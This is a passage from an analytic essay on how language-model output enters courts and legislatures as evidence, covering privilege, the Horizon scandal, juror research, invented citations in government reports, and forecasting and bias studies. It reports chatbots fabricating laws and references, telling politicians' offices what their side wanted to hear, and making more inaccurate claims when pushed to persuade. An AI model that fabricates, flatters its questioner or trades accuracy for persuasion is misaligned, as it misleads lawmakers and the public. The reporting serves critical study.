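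BJCL attributes the difference mainly to whether each court saw the chatbot as a tool or a third party. But it also matters that Warner was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had a lawyer who had not asked for the work. The crane owner's lawyer has a stronger claim than Heppner did, because preparing a client's case is the work the rule protects.

Neither dispute was about answers that the user wanted a court to believe. Once the owner's lawyer offers the model's diagnosis as evidence, Rule 502(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence may require the lawyer to disclose more. In a federal case, a party that intentionally waives protection for one item also waives it for undisclosed material on the same subject that "ought in fairness to be considered together" with it. Runs in which the same model blamed overloading clearly fit that description. A separate conversation about how to question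 the firm's witnesses does not, and the lawyer should be able to keep it private.

### Horizon and the English presumption

The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when only one side can examine a computer. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 that the Horizon computer system showed in his branch's accounts. He had no lawyer at trial and could not investigate Horizon properly. He lost in 2007, and the legal costs bankrupted him. Horizon's faults were not examined thoroughly until more than 500 claimants sued with outside funding. Their experts studied Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

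English courts presume that computers work properly. If a defendant shows that a computer may have been faulty, the burden of proof shifts to the party relying on it, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to raise a doubt is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

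Abolishing the presumption that computers are reliable might not have saved the sub-postmasters. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist's post on the Post Office Scandal blog, says that to the writer's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. Courts could have trusted Horizon out of habit. Still, a presumption makes that habit harder to challenge and gives a judge a reason to treat a request for error logs as speculative.

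Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reports that in February Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring the repealed 1984 rule. In March she proposed that courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The March version suits language models much better because it depends on whether the evidence is reliable rather than whether the computer was working properly.

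Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister, whom he had met, preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules (Parallel Parliament). Those rules can improve notice and disclosure, but may not be able to settle admissibility. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because admissibility is a matter of common law. The presumption is also common law, so abolishing it may require an Act of Parliament.

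The UK government has been cautious partly because proving that every device works could slow down cases. Its 2025 consultation therefore proposed that reform cover output that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records. It classed breathalyser readings as recorded material. The Alcotest errors make that choice look doubtful, although requiring full proof in every drink-driving case would be expensive. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, instead proposed three tiers of scrutiny, with a separate tier for complex probabilistic AI and the burden of proof on the prosecution. Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* proposes requiring certificates of reliability for software, similar to annual inspections for cars. A certificate for a general chatbot would need to name the task, because passing a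 test on one task is little evidence of reliability on another.

Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it "without having proper access to the system" (Parallel Parliament). Any reform should answer her question, because if a defendant needs evidence of a fault before seeing the error log, the prosecution can win by withholding it.

### Using the model's other answers against it

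Suppose the firm gets access to the model and runs the owner's prompt 20 times, and eight of the answers give overloading as the cause. When a human witness gives inconsistent accounts, lawyers can use the earlier one to attack the witness's credibility, which is called impeachment. The witness must normally get a chance to explain the inconsistency. Rule 806 drops that requirement when the speaker is absent and the court has admitted the speaker's hearsay, so it is a natural template for handling a machine's statements.

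Roth notes that the impeachment rules would need some changes because they are written for people. A judge need not wait for those changes, because Rule 104(e) already preserves a party's right to offer evidence about the weight or credibility of other evidence. The firm also need not prove the model reliable, because it is showing that the model does not give a stable answer, not asking the jury to rely on the model's statement that overloading broke the hook.

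The firm could cherry-pick too. If runs are independent, a steady model that gives the contrary answer in 10% of them has an 88% chance of giving it at least once in 20 runs. A single contrary printout is therefore almost no evidence that the model is unsteady. Eight contrary answers out of 20 would be about 500 times as likely from an unsteady model that gives the contrary answer in 40% of runs as from the steady one. The firm, like the owner, should have to report every run.

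Changing one fact in the prompt can reveal more than running the same prompt again. If the model gives corrosion as the cause in 18 of 20 runs using the owner's file, but in only four of 20 once the firm adds the load records, jurors can see that the original answer depended on an omission. Reversing the user's interest in the prompt can similarly show whether the answer depended on that interest.

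Jurors may overreact to a model's inconsistency. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human. An expert should explain to jurors how much inconsistency matters for the task the model was given.

### Questioning the model in court

Roth suggests that courts might one day require questioning of machines that can answer, to clear up ambiguities, pose hypotheticals and probe inconsistencies. Gless, in *AI Based Evidence in Criminal Trials*, imagines a lawyer asking a BMW where it was at 8:42 p.m. and the car answering from its stored navigation data.

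Unlike the car, which has a record of the event, the language model has no memory of the hook. Asking it to explain its answer would only give the jury another statement to evaluate. A hypothetical question about the load records is better because it shows how the output changes with the facts, although one answer in court comes from only one run of the model.

Live questioning of a model is therefore more like an experiment than cross-examination. When an experiment recreates disputed conditions, American courts generally require it to match them closely. Here that means using the same model version, documents and settings. Nobody can predict exactly what the model will write, and it might mention the firm's insurance, which the judge would normally keep from the jury. A recorded test before trial lets the judge remove such material and lets both sides check the method.

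The person who ran the test should still testify. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to the legal scholars Cheng and Nunn, supports their proposal to let opponents examine standardised processes directly, but rejects the view that this makes courtroom safeguards a waste of time. In the crane case, the firm's lawyer could ask the tester why the prompt left out the load records, and the answer would give the court information that the model's own explanation does not.

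Gless recommends borrowing parts of Germany's approach, in which experts usually work for the court. American judges can already appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706, though they rarely do. A neutral tester would be particularly useful when one side cannot afford its own.

### What jurors make of AI evidence

Runyon (2025) warns in *AI evidence in jury trials* that jurors are prone to treat AI output as factual. The claim is plausible, but it is a practitioner's view, not an experimental result. Roth sees a risk that jurors might either defer to a machine because it seems objective or distrust it because it seems complicated.

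No published experiment appears to have asked human mock jurors to weigh a language model's statement about a disputed fact, with and without a warning. In the closest work, *Hypothetical Courtroom*, participants judged a human expert witness. The study used four written cases about a psychopathic defendant, varying whether the expert used AI, the expert's gender and the type of scientific evidence. It reports a significant drop in confidence in the expert. But four cases are too few to cover every combination of those features, so the effect of AI would be hard to isolate.

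Researchers have also used models as jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tests how models respond to emotional statements by defendants, and acknowledges that the models' behaviour may change with new versions. These simulations cannot replace human jurors. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell compared GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with real people in mock trials involving redacted confessions. The models repeatedly failed to reproduce people's interpretations of the evidence.

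Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) gave 897 people written testimony about either a fingerprint match or a newer method of comparing voices. Information about error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds for fingerprints, but had no such effect for the voice comparison, which people already distrusted. A warning about a language model may likewise matter most to jurors who trust it.

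A warning can also make jurors more sceptical without making them more accurate. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) showed 335 mock jurors a murder trial in which the eyewitness identification was either strong or weak. Some received New Jersey's detailed instruction on the weaknesses of eyewitnesses, and the others received a standard one. The odds of conviction were about 2.5 times as high with the standard instruction. But the detailed instruction reduced belief in strong and weak identifications equally. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" could have the same effect, leading jurors to discount a model tested on 200 hooks as much as an untested one.

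Limiting instructions, which tell jurors to use evidence for only one purpose, may not be reliable protection either. A 2006 review by Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies (8,474 participants) of a related instruction, which tells jurors to disregard inadmissible evidence. The instruction did not reliably remove the evidence's influence, though it worked better when the judge gave a reason. In experiments, sitting judges also often struggled to ignore information they should not use. If the jury sees the firm's contrary runs, the judge should explain that the runs bear on whether the model is consistent, and why they do not prove overloading.

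For the diagnosis itself, a specific instruction seems more promising than a general warning. The judge could tell jurors that the model gave corrosion as the cause for 85 of 100 hooks that had corroded and for 20 of 100 that had not, and that nobody had tested it on hooks from harbour cranes. Researchers could test whether this helps by showing some mock jurors a statement from a well-tested model and others a statement from a poor one, with or without the instruction. A good instruction would reduce reliance on the poor model more than on the well-tested one. With 200 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error for that difference would be about 14 percentage points, so a convincing study would probably need several thousand participants.

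## How machine-written statements enter legislatures

In the crane case, the servicing firm can ask a judge to exclude the model's answer or to order the owner to produce the other runs. A legislator who hears that a $20 minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 4% can do neither. Several people may also have relayed the figure before the legislator hears it. Suppose a restaurant owner asks a language model about the bill and puts its answer in a letter to the committee. A staff member copies the figure into a briefing, and a legislator then tells the chamber that the committee "received evidence" of a 4% fall. That is true, but listeners can't tell that a language model produced the number.

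Legislatures differ in their details, but a factual claim usually arrives by one of these routes.

| Route | Who vouches for the claim | Usual check | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral evidence to a committee | The witness | Members' questions | Prosecution or contempt, usually only for a deliberate lie |
| Written evidence | Whoever submits it | Staff look at relevance and form, seldom at facts | The same in principle |
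| Research service | The service and its analysts | Review by colleagues | Lost reputation, perhaps discipline |
| Staff briefing | The aide who wrote it | Whatever the member's office requires | Possibly the aide's job |
| Government report | The department or its contractor | Review before publication, then outside readers | Embarrassment, sometimes a refund |
| Bill summary | The sponsor's office or a neutral drafting office | Anyone can compare it with the bill | A correction |
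| Floor speech | The member | Opponents' replies | Discipline for deliberately misleading the house |

Most of these penalties are for lying. Under American federal law, false sworn testimony is perjury only if the witness does not believe it, and the separate offence of making a false statement to a congressional investigation requires knowing that the statement is false. A restaurant owner who trusted the chatbot has committed neither offence. Legislators have even more protection, because the US Constitution and the English Bill of Rights of 1689 prevent courts from questioning what they say in debate.

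Since 1988 the Australian Senate has had a stricter rule, which forbids witnesses to give evidence that they do not believe "on reasonable grounds" to be true. This rule is much better suited to false statements from language models, because the typical witness who repeats one believes it but has not checked it. Whether a chatbot's answer amounts to reasonable grounds would depend on the question, but for a forecast of teenage employment it surely would not.

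### Evidence to committees

Australia also has some of the best-documented failures. In 2023 a group of accounting academics sent a Senate inquiry false allegations about big consulting firms, including one about a wage-theft scandal at KPMG that never happened. ACS's *Australian academics caught in generative AI scandal* reports that one of the academics, James Guthrie, admitted using Google's Bard chatbot for research, and that the group "unreservedly apologised".

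Senator Richard Colbeck later described what may have been the same case, though he said it involved a joint committee. According to iTnews' *Parliament published a submission containing AI-drafted 'inaccuracies'*, he told colleagues that committee staff had limited capacity to check submissions and that the error came to light only when the accused party complained. By then the committee had published the allegations under parliamentary privilege, which protects them from defamation suits. Someone falsely accused in chatbot-generated text may therefore have no remedy except asking the committee to withdraw the document.

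The Senate's clerk, Richard Pye, said that the submission had seemed plausible. He hoped that a trial of Microsoft's Copilot might lead to a way of flagging AI-generated passages as submissions arrive. But he warned against dismissing such submissions without considering them, because AI can help people who would otherwise struggle to address Parliament. His warning is a good reason not to rely on such a flag. It would mark an accurate letter that someone with poor English had used AI to write, and miss a false AI-generated allegation that a professor had reworded.

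Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) reports that in September 2026 *The Guardian* identified at least 39 documents submitted to Australian lawmakers that misstated scientific research or cited studies that do not exist. We can't calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many documents were examined. Downie's *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* (2026) reports that some submissions to a Senate inquiry into climate misinformation contained fake content generated by AI.

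That inquiry had 247 written submissions. If each cited ten sources and a clerk took two minutes to look up each one, checking them all would take about 82 hours. Checking five randomly chosen sources per submission would halve the time. If a quarter of the references in a long list were invented, five checks would find at least one of them about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). This is a quick test for invented studies, but someone would have to read the real studies to catch a submission that misreports their findings.

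### Research services and briefings

Many legislatures employ researchers so that members need not depend on lobbyists for information. At the Congressional Research Service, for example, analysts answer to colleagues for what their reports contain. In South Dakota, a Legislative Research Council reviews every bill before it reaches the session's list. Its head, John McCullough, recently asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue, and the tool cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, which has no such law either (Hult, 2026, *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*). McCullough knew where to check and went no further, but a legislator without his training might have repeated the citation in committee.

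State Senator Amber Hulse used AI in a safer way. Colleagues gave her two days to find out which states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide, and she used AI summaries to learn where to look in other states' codes. Used this way, a model's statement helps locate the evidence, which is the statute itself.

One of her colleagues in the lower house, Kent Roe, told Hult that he asks the tool the same question ten times. He concludes that it is not working if all ten answers differ, and that it is "doing its job" if nine are very similar. The first conclusion is sound, but nine similar answers can all be wrong, because a model can repeat a mistake.

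Bill summaries produced for a member's own use are harder to check because nobody else sees them. Some Kansas legislators told reporters they had used chatbots to summarise a bill before a hearing or vote, according to KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*. The state had no guidelines on the practice. In February 2026 the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days, and Representative Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, who reads the testimony herself, said colleagues were turning to chatbots "because they have no other choice". Altaf Uddin, the legislature's chief information technology officer, opposes using AI to draft bills because adding or dropping a "not" can change what a bill means. A summary can contain the same kind of error, and if a member relies on it to vote but never mentions it, opponents have no chance to correct the mistake.

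In Washington, oversight of AI use falls mostly to individual congressional offices. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* reports, based on interviews and internal policies, that both chambers allow staff to use several chatbots for official work. House guidance forbids staff to enter constituents' information into AI tools or use AI to generate deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation, but none of these prohibitions requires anyone to check facts. Staff who break the rules could in theory lose access, be fired or even go to prison, but nobody the newspaper asked knew of any case of formal discipline.

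The lawyers who put bills into legal form catch some errors. Your Democracy's *a flood of error-ridden AI-generated legislation* (2026) relays a *Politico* report that congressional lawyers are spending more and more time rewriting bills drafted by chatbots. Their job is to make the text work as law, so they could correct every drafting error in a minimum-wage bill while its supporters and opponents argued from invented forecasts.

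Outside groups also send briefings to legislators. In early 2026 the OurFutures Institute, based at the University of Sydney, used a review of the evidence to support a request for A$20 million for gambling education. *Concerns ‘AI slop’ used by University of Sydney-based institute to lobby* (Pam, 2026), a repost of a *Guardian* story, reports that at least ten politicians and officials received the review. The newspaper found at least 21 references that had a broken link, linked to a different paper, or cited a paper that apparently did not exist. It also found statements that the cited papers did not support (Briefly's *AI reference errors cloud gambling education funding bid*). Senator David Pocock did his own preliminary check and objected. Because the review went straight to politicians' offices, catching its errors depended on a politician or journalist checking the references.

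### Government reports with invented references

A government report usually gets more trust than a lobbyist's letter, and three reports from 2025 did not deserve it.

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author of a paper on adolescent anxiety, but she said she had not written it. Some web addresses in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT leaves behind. The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and replaced the references.

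In August 2025 Newfoundland and Labrador received a 418-page education accord, a ten-year plan for its schools. CBC News found that it contained at least 15 citations to sources that did not exist. One cited a film called *Schoolyard Games*, which appears in a university style guide as a made-up example of a citation. Either a chatbot or a careless person could have copied the example, and in both cases the citation is not evidence about schools.

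Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. Chris Rudge, a law professor, found about 20 errors in it, including references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a judge. The quotation troubled him more than the false academic references, and he described it as "misstating the law to the Australian government" (Above the Law's *Law Professor Catches Deloitte Using Made-Up AI Hallucinations In Government Report*). Deloitte reissued the report, disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund part of its fee.

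In all three cases, outsiders found the errors, and only after publication. A legislator who relies on a report has to assume that its authors read their sources, and an invented study shows that they did not do so for at least one claim. Some of the conclusions may still be right, and children may well be suffering from the problems that the MAHA report describes.

The report on a A$3.48 million trial of age-checking technology, commissioned for Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, contained citation errors. Its writers conceded in 2026 that they had used ChatGPT for editing but denied that it had caused the errors (AInauten's *AI Halluzinationen im Report zu Australiens Social Media Verbot*). They may be right. Arguments about whether AI was to blame can distract from the fact that a senator who wants to know whether the technology works needs the correct sources either way.

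### Summaries and speeches on the record

In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida filed an amendment to the annual defence bill, with a summary for the House Rules Committee's public record. The first line of the summary included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) notes that a corrected summary reportedly replaced the original, and that Luna said her staff had used Claude for the summary but not for the amendment.

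The time stamp got the attention, but the same line also included the claim that something was "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)", a bill from an earlier session. A committee would find this useful to know if it is true. Anyone could test the claim by comparing the two texts, and the test would be the same if an aide had written the line unaided.

Two weeks earlier, Bill Oliver, a member of New Brunswick's legislature, had read a chatbot's stock phrase aloud during a speech. Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) reports that he announced "a more natural, flowing version of that section". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026) places two such passages in the official recording, about 20 and 26 minutes into the 34-minute speech. Politicians have always read words that other people wrote, but Oliver apparently had not read these beforehand. That is a better reason to doubt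 his facts than his use of a chatbot, and it would apply equally if a careless aide had written the speech.

Other members have quoted a model openly. On 5 February 2026 Al Novstrup told the South Dakota House that he was not qualified to judge off-label prescribing, then read out parts of an AI summary of a Google search. He was supporting a bill to make it easier to get ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine, which some people promote as COVID-19 remedies. Hult reports that he urged colleagues to be sceptical of the summary but to "give it consideration".

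In Canada's House of Commons in June, the Liberal member Mark Gerretsen photographed a Conservative motion and asked an AI for its opinion. He read out its reply, which said the motion cherry-picked economic figures, and asked a colleague whether "AI got it right this time" (openparliament.ca). He tried to read out the AI's response again later that day, but the record shows his remarks breaking off before he reached it (openparliament.ca, 2026). The joke depended on the AI seeming neutral. But the reply, as he read it, made the serious charge that the motion "cherry-picks metrics" without citing any metric to support it, and the chamber heard only one answer to one prompt.

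### Announcing who wrote the words

Senator Steve Chan introduced the New York State Senate's *compulsory artificial narrative disclosure for official rhetoric (CANDOR) act* (2026), or S10692, on 9 September 2026. The bill would apply to any state legislator whose remarks AI had drafted "in whole or in part". Before delivering them, the legislator would have to state the approximate percentage of AI-generated text and declare that the words were "not the product of my own organic intellect". A legislator who failed to do so would face an immediate point of order, a formal objection that a member has broken the rules. The official record would carry a permanent warning that the remarks lacked "Proven Human Origin".

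The percentage would be hard to calculate, and the bill provides no method. If a model writes a page and an aide rewrites every other sentence, the figure could be 50%, or 100% if one counts the ideas. The bill also provides no way to establish who wrote a speech when the member denies using AI. Few members will leave in a phrase that reveals it, as Oliver did, and the humiliating wording gives them a strong incentive to keep quiet.

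A more basic limitation is that S10692 covers who wrote a speech, which doesn't establish whether its claims are true. A member who got the 4% wage figure from a chatbot but wrote the rest of the speech personally could argue that AI had not drafted the remarks. A member who took a figure from a published study, checked it, and had a model tidy the paragraph would have to make the announcement, so listeners would be warned about the better-supported figure.

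A warning that AI drafted a passage could convey little about whether its claims are right, as some made-up figures show. Suppose members make 1,000 factual claims, half of them in passages that AI drafted, and that 450 of those 500 claims are right, compared with 460 of the other 500. A listener who doesn't know who drafted a claim should think it 91% likely to be right. The warning lowers that to 90%. Checking the claim would be far more informative. If a check passes 98% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a claim that passes is 99% likely to be right.

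The announcement would be a more useful warning if AI-drafted claims were much less accurate than others, say 60% accurate compared with 92%. That may be true for some members and subjects, but listeners cannot learn which ones from a rule that treats all AI drafting alike. Novstrup disclosed everything the New York bill would require except a percentage, and his colleagues still did not know whether the drugs worked.

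Disclosure has other uses, since voters may reasonably want to know whether their representative thinks through an issue or reads out whatever a machine produces. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office goes further by forbidding staff to generate final products such as floor speeches with AI, and it enforces the ban with unannounced inspections (The Washington Post). Both measures are sensible ways to protect a member's own judgement and voice, but they do not ensure that the facts in a speech are correct, even one written entirely by hand.

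### Guidance that asks for accuracy

Rules on truth are often older and plainer. In its *Guide to written evidence*, the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament) advises people who send evidence to its committees to support their views with evidence and not to be dishonest. The advice to support views with evidence matters more, because an honest person who believes a chatbot could still mislead a committee.

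South Oxfordshire District Council, an English local authority, has one of the clearest policies combining disclosure with responsibility for accuracy. It asks people who use AI in a submission to declare it, review everything, accept full responsibility for accuracy, and make sure that the facts and evidence are correct. Officials can use the declaration to identify submissions where invented references are a particular risk, while the other requirements address the accuracy of the claims. Ontario's draft court rules similarly combine disclosure with proof of reliability, but a judge there can refuse to admit the evidence. A committee that adopted the council's wording would still need someone to check the references.

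British civil servants who use AI to draft advice for ministers must read the draft to make sure it is accurate and relevant, according to government guidance described in a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministers*. Reading the draft is enough to notice a garbled sentence but not a plausible false statistic, and the Australian clerk's experience suggests that false material often reads well.

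The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, issued guidelines on AI in December 2024. They are mainly for parliaments as institutions and recommend small pilot projects, strong human oversight, transparency and training (IPU, 2024). In a summary, the IPU states that AI should "augment, not replace" human decisions. This principle is reasonable, but it does not settle how a committee should treat a number from a chatbot, because a member who votes on the basis of a false forecast is still making a human decision.

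Some parliaments are also providing their own systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament was testing EPGenAI Hub, which would give members and staff access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reports that about 2,100 people, roughly 20% of staff, already used AI every day. Committee chairs had complained of a surge in amendments, some citing laws that do not exist. An official platform can stop people from pasting confidential drafts into public chatbots. But EPGenAI Hub offers models from the same companies, so it will not by itself stop citations of invented laws. Checking every cited law against the EU's own database before anyone could file an amendment would do more to prevent them.

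The US House's version of Copilot has a different safeguard. It refuses to criticise parties or politicians, which avoids some embarrassment but would not prevent it from producing a wrong figure for teenage employment in neutral language.

Britain's House of Commons uses AI for a much narrower job. Its tool lists earlier written questions that are at least 80% similar to a new one, so that staff can spot duplicates. When the Conservative member Kevin Hollinrake asked what assessment the House had made of its accuracy, the reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) was that staff found it helpful and remained responsible for reviewing the questions. The reply included no accuracy figure, but that may not matter much for this task, because a clerk can tell whether two questions are duplicates by reading them both. Rereading the 4% figure, by contrast, would not help a clerk know what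 would happen to teenage employment.

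## When a model's answer can be cited in a policy debate

A legislator who wants to repeat a model's statement that a $20 minimum wage would cut teenage employment by 4% should first find out whether the model took the figure from a study, calculated it or forecast it. The answer may also include a value judgement, such as that the bill is a bad idea.

| Kind of statement | Example | What to do with it |
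|---|---|---|
| Report of a source | "A study found that teenage employment fell by 4%." | Read the study and cite it instead. |
| Calculation | "A 33% wage rise would cut teenage employment by 4%." | Redo the sum and state the assumptions. |
| Forecast | "Teenage employment will be 4% lower if the bill passes." | Find out how accurate the model's similar forecasts have been. |
| Value judgement | "The bill is not worth the lost jobs." | Argue for or against it, but don't offer it as evidence. |

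If a legislator asks the model where it got the figure, the model may invent the explanation too. If it names a study, the legislator can look it up. The study might cover only a rise from $10 to $12 in one state, which would be weak evidence about a rise to $20.

Suppose instead that the model calculated the figure. It started from a minimum wage of $15, so that a $20 minimum is a rise of 33%, and assumed an elasticity of 0.12, meaning that each 1% rise cuts teenage employment by 0.12%. Multiplying the two gives a 4% fall in teenage employment. But where the minimum is the federal $7.25, a $20 minimum is a rise of 176%, and the same calculation gives a 21% fall. Once the calculation is public, opponents can dispute the elasticity or the starting wage, and it no longer matters that a model did the multiplication.

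Value judgements need argument rather than proof. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, which does economic analysis for Congress, estimated that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. Two members of Congress could accept both numbers and vote differently. A model's opinion that the trade-off is worthwhile would not be evidence, and neither would an economist's, though the reasons behind the opinion might be good. A member who is persuaded by a model's reasons can adopt them and defend them as their own.

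### How well models forecast

AI systems have become very good at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

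Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

A tournament with live human opponents gives similar results. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions. The bots lost by an average of 1.25 points per question, where zero would mean equal accuracy. A year earlier they had lost by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points in the summer round. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

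A legislator's chatbot probably forecasts less accurately than these bots. The spring winner ran several searches in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. Metaculus also entered simpler bots that gave a model some news and a standard prompt. Only one of them finished in the top 20 of 173. The difference may not last. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

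The questions were also mostly short-term. A typical one in the spring tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. Employers, however, may take years to adjust to a new minimum wage. A legislator could reasonably cite a well-tested system's forecast of next quarter's unemployment rate, along with its record on similar questions, but that record would be much weaker support for the 4% figure.

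### Policy effects that nobody can score

The 4% is a claim about what the law would cause, but we can never observe teenage employment both with and without the higher wage. Suppose the bill passes and employment falls by 6% in the following year. If a recession would have cut it by 5% anyway, the law caused little of the drop, but if employment would otherwise have grown, the law reduced it by more than 6%. Economists can estimate the missing outcome from similar places that kept their old wage, but they often disagree about which places are similar, so their estimates are a poor standard for scoring a model.

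A forecaster could instead predict employment on the condition that the bill passes. Anyone can score that prediction if the bill passes, but it doesn't isolate the bill's effect. As Alexander explains with an example about elections, whatever makes the condition come true may also affect the outcome. For instance, if legislatures raise the minimum wage mostly when the economy is strong, employment could be high after such laws even if the laws reduced it. AI systems have also been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap about a year earlier, and that the experts he consulted believed AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

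Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can replay them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) saved simulated worlds and ran each one forward 1,000 times to get good estimates of the true probabilities. In a strategy game about competing civilisations, 24 models made forecasts, learned one true fact about what happened next, and revised their forecasts. When the fact mattered, they revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged the size of the revision so badly that, on average, their forecasts did not improve.

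The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where they predicted infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 with complete answers beat a crude baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings where they could, so the results may understate what the models can do. Still, a model that can usually predict the direction of a change may be far off on its size, and a legislator who cites "4%" is relying on the size.

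Asking for a range helps less than one might hope. In the strategy game, the ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77% of them, depending on the model. If a chatbot says the wage effect is "between 1% and 9%", the true figure may well lie outside that range.

A committee could still test something close to the wage claim. Many places schedule minimum-wage increases years in advance. The committee's staff could record the model's forecasts of teenage employment in those places and later compare its errors with those of economists who forecast the same figures. Success would show that the model can predict employment when wages rise, but not that it can separate the effect of the wage from other influences on employment.

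### Political slant

A model with a good overall record could still favour one side on a contested bill. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models for political bias on about 500 prompts and reported that GPT-5 showed roughly 30% less than earlier models. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of such bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so the rate across all answers is weak evidence of how often its answers about a minimum-wage bill are biased.

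In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that pairs opposing requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay against it, and grades whether the model helps equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Each company used its own model as the grader. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) instead asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. Both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of 30 questions.

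None of these studies measured whether the answers were accurate. People may see a slant in a correct answer, and a model that writes equally good essays for and against a $20 minimum wage could still give everyone the wrong employment figure. Equal treatment can also mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side.

A model that describes the evidence as supporting whichever party is asking is more worrying for a legislature. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes small tests with prompts of the kind an official might write. One test involved replies to two German politicians' offices, which had both asked for an evidence-based answer about AI regulation. The reply to the centre-left office was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the reply to the centre-right office was that it favoured caution, both with "Medium" confidence.

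AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the emails also described each office's concerns, so the test can't separate the effect of the name from ordinary sycophancy. The reversal also did not happen with every prompt. In another test, the only change was the organisation credited with an argument for nuclear power. A model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 when the source was a university institute and 0.58 when it was a foundation that opposes nuclear power. Many people would give the higher rating when the foundation was the source, since an argument that convinces an opponent may be unusually strong.

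A legislator can repeat the test that changed who was asking about the hook, this time asking about the wage bill as a supporter and then as an opponent. If the model answers about 1% to the supporter and about 7% to the opponent, neither side should cite the model.

### Persuasive answers and accurate ones

Even if the legislator finds the model's explanation of the 4% convincing, that is poor evidence that it is right, because models can argue convincingly for either side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots argue about raising the federal minimum wage to $15. Chatbots arguing against the increase shifted opinion by about 14 percentage points, compared with an estimated 6 for a human campaign advertisement. In a second experiment, the chatbots argued against each participant's existing view and were persuasive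 in both directions.

Making a model more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The instruction that persuaded people most was to provide facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers predicted would be most persuasive overall, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with the usual 6, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

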